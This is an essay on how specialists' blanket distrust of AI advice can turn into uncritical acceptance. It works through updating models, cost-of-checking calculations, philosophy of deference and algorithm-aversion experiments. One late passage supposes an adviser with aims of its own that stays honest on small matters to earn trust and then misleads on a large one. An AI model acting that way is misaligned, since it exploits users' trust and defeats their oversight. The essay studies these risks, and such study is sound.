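# How blanket expert discounting of AI advice can flip into uncritical acceptance

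## Two ways to doubt AI advice, and the claim that one of them is fragile

Physicians, forecasters, scientists and other specialists increasingly work with AI systems that recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. Some specialists give a recommendation less weight simply because an AI produced it, regardless of its content. This habit, called blanket discounting, looks cautious and does stop some bad advice, but it may protect people only while the AI has a poor reputation. Once the AI has been right often enough, specialists may lose that doubt without replacing it with any other check, and so accept wrong arguments that are well written.

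In an invented case, an AI tool reads a chest scan with a small lung nodule and recommends no follow-up because the nodule has not grown in two years. Two radiologists overrule it and order the follow-up. One does so because the advice comes from an AI, and he does not let software decide who goes home. The other opened the scan from two years ago and saw that the tool had measured a different nodule. Both decisions are correct, and they would look identical in the hospital's records.

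Then the tool improves. An internal audit finds it right in 19 cases out of 20, colleagues start to praise it, and he sees it catch two things he had missed. A month later it makes the same kind of mistake, in equally confident wording. He rejected the earlier recommendation only because of the tool's reputation, which has since improved, so he accepts this one. She opens the old scan again, unless the audit has persuaded her that she can skip it.

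Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes a similar case. One reader accepts a claim because it sounds scientific and another rejects it for the same reason. He calls this "the same failure with the sign reversed", since neither reader has considered the content. The radiologist is reasonable to give weight to a record of 19 in 20, which is good evidence, and he would probably do worse if he ignored it. But it raises his acceptance just as much for the twentieth case as for the other nineteen.

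The question is pressing because AI systems now perform well enough to weaken people's doubts. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that they match and sometimes exceed human performance in medical diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting. Kubsch cites a physicist who, with an AI partner, finished in two weeks a calculation that would have taken him months alone. He also cites a check of research proposals that a frontier model had drafted without access to the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated.

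### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

*Trust* is what a person believes or reports about how dependable an adviser is. *Reliance* is what the person does with the advice, whether adopting it, adjusting towards it or ignoring it. Researchers make this distinction fairly consistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on human–AI decisions, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance doesn't always match trust. For example, a radiologist may distrust a tool but follow it because forty scans are waiting. A survey in which physicians report growing trust is therefore weak evidence about what they would do with a wrong recommendation.

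When the advice is a number, a common measure of reliance is the *weight of advice*. A person makes an estimate, sees the adviser's figure and then gives a final estimate. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, compute the weight like this:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Say a radiologist puts a child's bone age at 120 months, the AI's figure is 132, and she settles on 123. She has moved 3 months out of a possible 12, so the weight is 0.25. Staying at 120 would give 0, splitting the difference at 126 would give 0.5, and full adoption would give 1. (If her first estimate had been 132 as well, the formula would divide by zero, and Bogert and colleagues drop such cases.)

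Two specialists can give AI advice the same average weight but respond differently when it is wrong. Suppose half of the advice is wrong. One specialist always moves a quarter of the way towards the advice. Another moves halfway when it is right and doesn't move when it is wrong. Both have an average weight of 0.25. The first is practising *blanket discounting*, which means giving AI advice less weight whether it is right or wrong. The second shows *selective resistance*, which means rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which advice was wrong and score responses to right and wrong advice separately. The same is needed to identify *uncritical acceptance*, where a person adopts advice without examining it and so accepts wrong advice about as often as right advice.

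Those terms describe behaviour, while two others describe what a person's doubt is based on. An adviser's *track record* is the set of successes and failures the person has seen or heard about. A *content check* is an examination of the facts and reasoning in the advice and how well it fits the case. Sperber and colleagues (2010) draw the same distinction in *Epistemic Vigilance*, an account of how people guard against misinformation from one another. They separate vigilance towards the source (who to believe) from vigilance towards the content (what to believe). They point out that a logical proof is believable even when it comes from someone untrustworthy, and that a contradiction is unbelievable even when it comes from a trusted friend.

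Selective resistance to AI advice does not prove that people checked its content. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, several of them from medical diagnosis, and looked at the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People were somewhat selective, switching to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. But the people who received wrong advice in this comparison were the ones whose first answer was correct, and people who know the answer may hold on to it more firmly without examining the advice.

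Doubt about a source can also go together with closer attention to the content. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 lay participants to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale, with different labels for who had written them. Comments containing a fallacy averaged 3.35 under a "human" label and 2.53 under an "AI" label, while sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Blanket discounting would have lowered the ratings of sound comments too. However, fallacious comments with no label averaged 2.40, so it seems more likely that the human label made readers lenient than that the AI label made them careful, and in either case real people don't divide as neatly as the two radiologists.

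### Four premises

The claim that blanket discounting can flip into uncritical acceptance breaks into four premises:

1. Much expert doubt about AI advice is blanket.
2. Reliance follows the track record.
3. When reliance rises, no content check takes over from the lost doubt.
4. Fluent wrong advice then gets through.

Each needs its own evidence, and good support for one does little for its neighbours.

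Testing premise 1 requires giving experts both right and wrong advice, because low reliance alone proves little. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This suggests that they discounted good advice, but leaves open whether they would have discounted bad advice even more. Comparing AI with human advisers also helps, because people discount human advice too. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) summarises older research showing that decision makers often revise only partway towards advice, and that how far they go depends on what they already know, how uncertain they are, how expert the adviser seems and what is at stake. Some apparent doubt about AI may therefore be a general reluctance to change one's mind.

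The natural test of premise 2 is an experiment in which people receive repeated advice and the experimenter controls how often it is right. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err, supports the claim that visible failures lower reliance. The claim that visible successes raise it, which the flip requires, is less well supported. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that reliance on a chatbot followed its record only when participants learned the correct answer after each decision. Reliance also tended to start high and fall with evidence of error, instead of building up with success. However, participants in the first experiment were psychology undergraduates, who may have had little doubt to begin with. Sceptical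 specialists start with more, and usage records from real workplaces could show whether their reliance rises over months.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is also the hardest to observe. While the advice is good, a specialist who checks it and one who accepts it without checking will often make the same decisions, so a high acceptance rate can't distinguish them. Researchers can instead insert a wrong recommendation after a series of correct ones, or record whether people open the underlying scan, how long they look at it and what they ask.

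A serious objection to premise 3 comes from the account by Sperber and colleagues, in which understanding a message already calls up related beliefs, and people can notice a clash with those beliefs without looking for one. If they are right, some check on content is running all along and does not have to take over from anything. Kubsch accepts that this automatic check exists but thinks it is narrow, because it compares a claim only with the beliefs the message brings to mind. Deeper scrutiny takes effort and starts only past a threshold, and confident prose can keep a claim below that threshold. A person who accepts a correct answer because it sounded authoritative is therefore unprotected if the next confident answer is wrong.

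That is a theory, and Kubsch says that its central disposition remains untested, above all where an AI is confidently wrong. Two related findings give it some support. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice suspend judgement less often, even when the advice is wrong. Kubsch would want readers to suspend judgement when they cannot place a claim. Neither finding comes from a study that followed sceptical experts as their scepticism faded.

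As for premise 4, Kubsch gives a small example of fluent but wrong advice. Asked why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time, an AI might reply that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball during each ascent and so dissipates some of its kinetic energy. The terms are real, and gravity does do negative work on the way up. But gravity returns all of that energy on the way down, so the loss must happen elsewhere, when the ball deforms against the floor. Catching the error takes some knowledge of physics and the willingness to apply it to an answer that already uses the language of physics.

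The most direct evidence on premise 4 comes from trials in which researchers give experts wrong recommendations and count how many they adopt. Bernstein, a researcher who has tested radiologists with AI, told AJMC (2026), a US journal of managed care, that an AI's mistake can cause radiologists to err on cases they got right without it. But such a trial tests people at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the same radiologists would have resisted a year earlier, when they thought less of the tool. Premise 4 could also hold for people who never discounted AI advice. In that case the danger would be real, but lost doubt would not explain it.

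To test the whole sequence, a researcher would have to follow the same specialists from doubt to acceptance and know which pieces of advice were wrong. Few studies come close. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, meaning people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers, and the reviewers call the development of reliance over time under-explored. Field research can study specialists at work. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, for instance, draws on an in-depth study of diagnostic radiologists who used AI tools in three departments of a large US hospital. Interviews and usage records can also cover months. But in ordinary practice nobody has marked the wrong recommendations in advance, so this kind of evidence bears mainly on premise 2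 and much less on premises 3 and 4.

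## Theory: how trust based only on a track record switches from rejection to acceptance

The radiologist who overruled his tool on principle, then deferred to it after a good audit, may have followed the same rule throughout. He estimates how often the tool is right and accepts its recommendations once that estimate is high enough, regardless of what the scan in front of him shows.

### The updating rule

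A standard way to form such an estimate is to count each piece of advice as a success or an error and add the counts to a starting opinion:

estimated reliability = (S × p0 + c) ÷ (S + c + e)

Here p0 is the reliability a person expects before seeing any results, c is the number of successes, and e is the number of errors. S is the strength of the starting opinion, measured in cases, so S = 10 gives that opinion the same weight as ten observed results.

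In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use this rule as a benchmark for how people revise their beliefs about an AI. They estimate a person's S from the person's own predictions, made before each task, of what they would believe after the AI gave one right or wrong answer. Someone who starts at 50% and expects one success to take them to about 55% has an S of about 10. They also use 10 when a participant's predictions give no usable estimate. People follow the rule loosely at best (most of the beliefs participants reported did not change after feedback), but it shows what happens when someone considers only the track record.

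Suppose the radiologist starts at p0 = 0.5 with S = 10, and accepts advice when his estimate is at least 0.8. After 14 straight successes, his estimate is 19 ÷ 24, or about 0.79, and he still rejects all advice. A fifteenth success raises it to 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8, and he accepts all of it, though his opinion of the tool has hardly changed. An audit can cause the same switch in an afternoon. If it covered 20 scans and found 19 readings right, it would raise him from his starting estimate to 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8.

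Under this rule, acceptance is easy to reverse at first and becomes harder to reverse as successes accumulate. If the tool errs just after those fifteen successes, the estimate drops to 20 ÷ 26, or 0.77, and he goes back to rejecting its advice. It then takes four more successes to restore the estimate to 0.8. After 100 straight successes, the estimate is 105 ÷ 110, or 0.95, and it would take 22 consecutive errors to bring it below 0.8.

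Stronger initial doubt delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. He needs S × (0.8 − p0) ÷ 0.2 successes in a row. If he had started at p0 = 0.2, he would have needed 30, and if he had held his original opinion four times as firmly, with S = 40, he would have needed 60.

The switch is sudden because the decision is yes-or-no. With numerical advice, he could move a little further towards the tool each week, and his weight of advice would climb smoothly. A department whose members had different thresholds would also show a gradual rise on average, even if each member switched overnight. His later slowness to lose trust depends on the assumption that old cases count as much as new ones. If he kept his starting opinion but counted only the latest 40 cases, six straight errors would bring him back below 0.8.

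### What the switch does to his protection

A person's true acceptance rate, h, is the share of correct advice they accept, and their false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong advice they accept. The difference, h − f, is their selectivity, which is zero if their acceptance does not depend on whether the advice is right.

In this example, an AI answers yes or no in each of 1,000 cases. A specialist either accepts the answer or rejects it and sends the case to a slower procedure, such as review by a second reader. The rates below are invented, and it would take experiments to find out how selective real experts are.

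| Policy | Adviser's reliability | h | f | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket doubt | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80 of 400 | 480 of 600 |
| Blanket doubt | 95% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 of 50 | 760 of 950 |
| Blanket acceptance | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 47.5 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 |
| Selective checking | 95% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15 of 50 | 95 of 950 |

When the adviser is right 60% of the time, the specialist doubts it and stops 80% of its wrong answers. Once it is right 95% of the time and he has come to trust it, he stops only 5% of them. The number of wrong answers he accepts still falls from 80 to 47.5 per 1,000 cases, because the adviser makes far fewer. Patients are safer overall, but a patient who gets a wrong recommendation has almost no protection from it.

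He would not have done better by keeping his old doubt, unless accepting a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With the 95% adviser, blanket doubt accepts 37.5 fewer wrong answers than blanket acceptance but rejects 712.5 more right ones, which is 19 for every error avoided. His loss is relative to the selective expert, who accepts 15 wrong answers and rejects 95 right ones.

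### When checking is worth it

Those 95 rejections are the price of checking, and whether it is worth paying depends on the costs. Let a wrongly rejected right answer cost 1 and an accepted error cost K, and let r be the adviser's reliability. Someone who accepts everything (h = f = 1) pays (1 − r) × K per case on average. Someone who checks pays (1 − r) × f × K for the errors that get through, plus r × (1 − h) for the right answers turned away. Checking is therefore cheaper when

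K > r × (1 − h) ÷ [(1 − r) × (1 − f)]

With the selective expert's rates and a 95% adviser, checking stops 35 errors per 1,000 cases and rejects 95 right answers. Checking is therefore better than accepting everything only if an accepted error is more than 2.7 times (95 ÷ 35) as bad as a rejected right answer. With a 99% adviser, checking stops seven of the ten errors and rejects 99 right answers, so the break-even ratio rises to just over 14. With the 95% adviser, if an accepted error is more than 57 times as bad as a rejected right answer, the best policy is to reject everything and send all 1,000 cases to the second reader.

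With a threshold of 0.8, the radiologist acts as if accepting an error were four times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. If he cannot check, accepting is the better choice when (1 − r) × K is less than r, and the two sides are equal at r = 0.8 when K = 4. Because 4 is more than 2.7, by his own standard he should check the 95% adviser instead of accepting whatever it recommends, though he would be right to stop checking at 99%.

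At 95%, however, the margin is thin enough that counting the time spent on checking, which the calculation leaves out, can reverse the result. If the time lost to each check is a twentieth as bad as rejecting a right answer, the break-even rises from 2.7 to 4.1 and he should accept after all. A busy specialist who stops checking may therefore have judged the trade-off correctly.

### Errors that nobody notices

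These calculations use the adviser's true reliability, but the specialist has only his own count, and he counts the errors he misses as successes. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time and the specialist notices 30% of its errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and he notices 30, so the adviser looks right 970 times, or 97%. More experience does not correct this, because his estimate settles at 97%. If he noticed errors at the same rate, an adviser that was right only 40% of the time would look 82% reliable and would pass his threshold of 0.8 after about 150 cases.

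The inflated record also distorts the decision about whether to check. For an adviser that is actually right 90% of the time, checking is worthwhile once accepting an error is 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. For one that looks 97% reliable, that threshold appears to be 4.6. With his K of 4, the radiologist would conclude that checking wasn't worthwhile when it was well worth doing. If he then checks less, he notices fewer errors, and if he notices only 10% of them, the adviser looks 99% reliable.

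Missing information can preserve doubt in the same way. A specialist who rejects an AI's advice and never learns how the case turned out does not see the successes that would count in the AI's favour under the rule. He may stay sceptical for years while the tool improves, until he learns its whole record at once from an audit or a colleague's praise. This may be the most likely route to a sudden switch, since it does not require a long run of personal experience.

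### Why people judge the source and stop examining the content

A record-only rule is a simplification, but several psychological theories give reasons why people might come close to following it. *Epistemic Vigilance* describes an extreme case from animal research. Once a vervet or rhesus monkey has raised several false alarms, the others stop responding to its calls. Sperber and colleagues suspect that the other monkeys treat such a call as noise rather than interpreting it and then rejecting it. Presumably, the monkeys would ignore the call even if a leopard were really there.

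A reliable informant has to be competent and also has to intend to share what they know, and both can vary with the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. People can adjust their trust in this way, but it takes effort, and they often fall back on a general impression, which they form quickly. In an experiment that *Epistemic Vigilance* cites, participants rated faces for trustworthiness after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. A radiologist who decides that a tool is "good" has also formed a general impression, and applies it equally to the nodules the tool reads well and those it reads badly.

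Sperber and colleagues think people always check automatically whether a message clashes with their existing beliefs, so on their account the radiologist would keep checking even after his doubt has gone. But noticing a clash does not settle which side is wrong, and the better the tool's record, the more reasonable it looks for him to revise his own belief. If the tool reports no growth and he vaguely remembers a smaller nodule, he may conclude that his memory is at fault. In that case he accepts the tool's report even though the check has worked as it should.

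In the 1980s, the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a theory that distinguishes two routes to persuasion. People take the central route, weighing the arguments, when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as how expert the source seems. Opinions formed on the peripheral route tend to be less stable and to give way more easily when challenged. This fits the claim that blanket discounting is fragile, because "an AI wrote it" is a cue, and "the audit found it 95% accurate" is a stronger cue in the opposite direction. But the theory also gives reason to expect specialists to weigh the arguments, since they know the subject and usually care about the outcome, at least until fatigue or a long queue gets in the way.

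The two radiologists differ in how they judge the tool's first mistake. A third theory, which Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt called learned carelessness, explains how she might come to resemble him. When a person skips a precaution and nothing bad happens, they have saved effort, so they skip it again. After enough uneventful repetitions, they stop looking for signs of danger. Parasuraman and Manzey brought this idea into automation research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies of people who monitor automated systems or take advice from them. They report that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, as in most reading rooms.

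People with a good adviser get plenty of practice in skipping checks. The adviser that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors come to light 30% of the time, makes a visible mistake in only 3 cases in 100. Someone who stops checking therefore has a 54% chance of getting through the next 20 cases without seeing one. Each skipped check saves time immediately, while the harm from not checking is rare, delayed and often falls on somebody else.

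The updating rule raises a person's estimate of the adviser, whereas learned carelessness weakens the habit of checking and so pushes f up towards h. Carelessness can therefore affect people who never discounted AI advice. This weakens the suggestion that blanket doubters are in special danger, since the careful radiologist may also come to accept advice uncritically. However, she has a stronger habit of checking to lose, and while she still checks, she sees more of the tool's errors, which keeps her estimate closer to the truth.

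### The case for deferring without checking

A long line of philosophical argument holds that uncritical acceptance is often rational. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes many things without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could look into any one of them but not all, and for some, such as relativity, he suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to follow the evidence however long he tried. But he has good reason to believe that someone else has good reasons, and he argues that this is enough to make his belief rational. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, he argues, so it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself.

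The argument applies to experts too. Hardwig describes a physics experiment on charmed particles whose report listed 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the report was obtained. None of them could have done the work alone, and the result would have been obsolete by the time anyone had tried. Researchers who refused to rely on findings they had not verified would never reach the front of their field. A radiologist already relies on the physics of the scanner and on trials she has not rerun, and it is not obvious why relying on an AI with an excellent record should be different.

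Linda Zagzebski goes further. She holds that if an authority is more likely to be right than the person consulting it, its verdict should replace that person's own reasons, not just be added to them. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose there is no second reader, so that rejecting a yes means answering no. Anyone who simply follows the 95% adviser gets 950 answers right. The selective expert keeps 855 of the adviser's right answers and corrects 35 of its wrong ones, for a total of 890. Although her checking is skilled, she gets 60 fewer right than if she had followed the adviser every time. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, sees a tension between intellectual independence and the love of truth, because working out an answer oneself is typically not the best available way to reach it.

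Hardwig describes a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that it need not be, because people can collect evidence about a source without being able to judge the subject. If a passer-by states a difficult mathematical proposition, it matters whether the speaker is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. In another example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

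Goldman mainly discusses novices who must choose between rival experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that he and his successors tell novices to assess the experts rather than the issue because training gives experts a significant edge, so a novice who tries to settle the question directly is unlikely to succeed. A specialist with an AI adviser, unlike a novice, knows the subject. Goldman takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher the idea of direct calibration, in which scientists use their own knowledge of the subject to judge how far to trust a colleague. A radiologist can calibrate an AI tool in the same way on scans she understands well. But as the tool gets better than she is, she becomes less able to tell which of them is wrong when they disagree.

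These arguments show that accepting unexamined advice can be rational. A specialist should defer to a more reliable adviser when the case is ordinary and accepting a wrong answer would do about as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### Where deference fails

The most straightforward exception is when checking is easy and a mistake could do serious harm. Hardwig asks what to believe, but a radiologist also has to decide what to do. She can reasonably believe a tool's report that a nodule has not grown and still open the old scan, because looking takes a minute and a missed cancer could kill the patient. At 95% reliability the break-even ratio was 2.7, or 4.1 once checking took a little time, and the ratio for many medical errors is far higher.

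A record also covers only the kind of case that produced it. Suppose the tool has 100 straight successes on routine adult scans, and the hospital then starts using it on children, where it is right 60% of the time. The radiologist carries over his estimate of 0.95. Even if he notices every error, he will go through about 85 children's scans, with about 34 misread, before his estimate falls below 0.8. If he notices only 30% of the errors, the tool looks 88% reliable on the new cases and his estimate never falls below 0.8. Evidence about the source could still protect him, as it did the listener who saw the blindfold. He could ask which patients the developers tested the tool on, or whether it had received the earlier scan.

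Hardwig advises a layperson who doubts an expert to consult other experts. This works to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. If two advisers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong in one case out of 100. If they learned from the same flawed data, they may both be wrong in nearly ten cases out of 100. A second human reader who defers to the same AI tool adds no protection either, although the record will show two signatures. Each specialist may be right to defer, but the group then loses the people who would have found the shared error.

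The updating rule fails in a different way when the adviser has aims of its own. The rule treats every case as a draw from the same process, so it counts past successes as evidence about the next answer. But an adviser that wants to be believed can be honest in a hundred small matters and then mislead in a large one, just after the rule has set the adviser's reliability at 0.95. Joan, for example, may have an excellent record on prints she was not selling and still mislead a buyer about one she is.

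Hardwig allows for this. He says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or will not admit a mistake. He adds that bias matters less between peers, because they can test one another's arguments and will find it. A specialist who accepts advice on reputation alone loses that protection, so the adviser's motives matter as much to him as they would to a layperson.

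These exceptions do not require anyone to check everything. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 cases an accepted error is 20 times as bad as a wrongly rejected right answer, and that in the other 900 the two are equally bad. With a 95% adviser, the total loss is 145 units if every answer is accepted, 138.5 if every answer is checked, and 84.5 if only the 100 high-stakes cases are checked. Hardwig says that scientists similarly repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. A radiologist can often tell from the referral that a case is important, but he has to read what the tool wrote to notice that something is fishy.

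## Experiments: what people do after they see an AI make a mistake

Someone who tracks an adviser's record should lose only a little trust when a good adviser makes a mistake. People often lose much more when the adviser is a machine. A driver who picks a slow route usually thinks little of it, but may hesitate to use a satnav again after it picks one. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses a similar example to explain why people avoid algorithms that forecast better than humans do. It reports five studies that tested whether watching an algorithm work makes people less willing to use it.

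### Five studies of a single choice

The algorithm was a statistical model, a formula that turns a few facts into a forecast. It gave no reasons for its forecasts, so these studies cover only how people react to errors they can see, not to errors backed by a persuasive explanation.

In three of the studies, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read real applicants' data, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how well each student had done in the program, as a percentile of the class. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers.

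Study 1 randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and after each saw their own figure, the model's figure and the true result. Another also made 15 forecasts but never saw the model's. A third only watched the model make forecasts, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then had ten more students to forecast. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. Each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

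The other studies varied this design. In Study 2 everyone saw both forecasters, and the researchers changed the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b used the airline task, with ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast. In Study 4 the alternative to the model was a participant from Study 1.

| Study | Task | Participants | Model's rival | Human's extra error | Drop in choosing the model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
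| 1 | Business students | 361 | Self | 15% | 41 points |
| 2 | Business students | 206 | Self | 29% | No comparison group |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | Self | 97% | 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | Self | 90% | 16 points |
| 4 | Business students | 354 | Another person | 15% | 24 points |

The last column compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model's results. Its figures are the largest gaps, in percentage points, that fit the paper's test statistics. The real gaps should be close to these unless almost everyone or almost no one chose the model.

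The model forecast more accurately than the humans in every study. Yet in every study with a comparison group, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters, 610 saw the model make the smaller average error. Those 610 still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in Study 3a this difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the human make larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human. In Study 1, participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 by using their own.

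These results rest on a single choice made right after the practice forecasts, so the studies can't show whether people would have come back to the model later. Participants in Study 1 had watched the model miss repeatedly, by 23 percentiles on average, so no one was abandoning it over a single error. The choice was also all-or-nothing and close for many people, so a modest loss of confidence in the model was enough to change it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 to 3.2 among those who hadn't seen it perform and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had, while confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7.

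### Were they wrong to leave?

Participants started out far too optimistic about the model. In the control group of Study 1, people guessed that it would land within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but the bonuses imply a real figure of about 18%. Those who had only watched the model guessed 28%, which was much closer, yet they made the worse bet. They put their own success rate at 33%, when it was about 14%, so they wrongly expected to outperform the model.

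*Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of experiments, supports this reading. Aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error got smaller or the human's got larger, and participants did not abandon the AI when the two had made equal errors. They abandoned it when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, but not when it merely fell short of their hopes. On this account, people update quite sensibly but often overestimate how accurate the human is.

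That can't be the whole explanation. People in Study 1 who saw both forecasters estimated the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32%, yet they still tended to avoid the model. Similarly, control participants in Study 3b expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. Among those who had watched only the model, the estimates were about half as high, at 15 and 9. (The true figures were 6 and 2.) The updating rule predicts about the same drop from 30 to 15 when ten forecasts are added to an initial opinion weighted as six cases. But people still expected the model to do better than they would, and seeing it perform made them less likely to choose it anyway. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Everyone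 gave these ratings after choosing, however, so some may have been justifying their choice.

Dietvorst has since proposed another motive. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, he and Soaham Bharti suggest that people accept a greater chance of a very bad forecast for a greater chance of a very good one. They would then favor human forecasters, who vary more, even if they didn't dislike algorithms as such. This may be true in general, but it fits the airline study badly, since participants there thought the model was more likely to be perfect.

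### The same bad advice from a machine and from an expert

People also lose trust in human advisers who make mistakes. To isolate the effect of the adviser being a machine, a researcher has to give everyone the same advice and change only whom or what they are told it came from.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 participants from the United Kingdom each manage flood defences over ten rounds. In each round, participants forecast a river's level, saw a forecast from "an algorithm" or "an expert", revised their own and then learned the true level. The first forecast they were shown was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, but the next nine were good.

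Right after the bad forecast, the weight people gave the advice changed by about the same amount in both groups. The estimated difference was 0.01, but with so few people the true difference could be about 0.25 in either direction. By round ten, the weight on the algorithm's advice had risen by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's. That estimate is also uncertain because it comes from 76 people and is statistically significant only by a lenient standard unless the researchers adjust for people's initial expectations.

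Participants may have reacted less strongly to the one severe mistake because the screen also displayed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods. Dietvorst's participants had only the forecasts they had just seen to judge by. But longer exposure does not always make people more forgiving. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people through 18 days of financial predictions and found that they tended to use an algorithm's advice less when the advice was inaccurate.

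The flood experiment resembles the first half of the flip, in which a machine makes a costly mistake, gives good advice for a while, and gains influence. Leffrang and colleagues warn that overcoming people's reluctance could lead to blind use. But the experiment stopped after the ninth good forecast, so it couldn't show whether participants would have accepted another bad one uncritically.

### Explaining the errors, and letting people adjust the output

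Knowing why a tool fails should help people judge when to doubt it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's limitations and the kinds of errors it makes helped people avoid both relying on it too much and dismissing it. For example, a radiologist who knows that her tool sometimes measures the wrong nodule can check which nodule it measured.

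People are more willing to use a model they know makes mistakes if they can change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 participants to predict 20 school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

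People who chose the model adjusted its forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and those who could overrule ten forecasts changed 8.5 on average. In another study, the amount of adjustment allowed did not affect how many people chose the model. In a further study, being able to adjust the forecasts kept people from losing confidence in the model after it erred and made them more willing to keep using it.

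Reliance more than doubled here, though the model's record had not changed and nobody had become better at spotting its mistakes. The participants who could overrule ten forecasts had a chance to save their changes for the ones that looked wrong, but they did no better than people who could make only small changes to each forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite older research in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse.

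In forecasting, participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more. But feeling in control can remove people's doubts even when they haven't checked the content. A specialist who can edit an AI's draft report may be comfortable signing it whether or not she has compared it with the scan.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments, with 1,167 participants, in which people used an algorithm more when it was simply labeled as "learning". By contrast, participants in Dietvorst's studies had rated themselves as better than the model at learning from mistakes.

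### Professional forecasters, and an AI that corrects an expert

Students and online workers have little to lose when they ignore a model. Demand planners forecast how much of each product a business will sell for a living, and they usually start from a computer's forecast. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system.

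Poor forecasts led people to make larger adjustments when the system was an AI than when it was a traditional model with identical performance. John Aloysius, one of the researchers, attributes this to higher expectations of AI, which make the disappointment greater. As the systems improved, people adjusted the forecasts less. Reliance among working professionals therefore seems to rise and fall with a system's record, as premise 2 requires, and the name "AI" makes the response to errors stronger.

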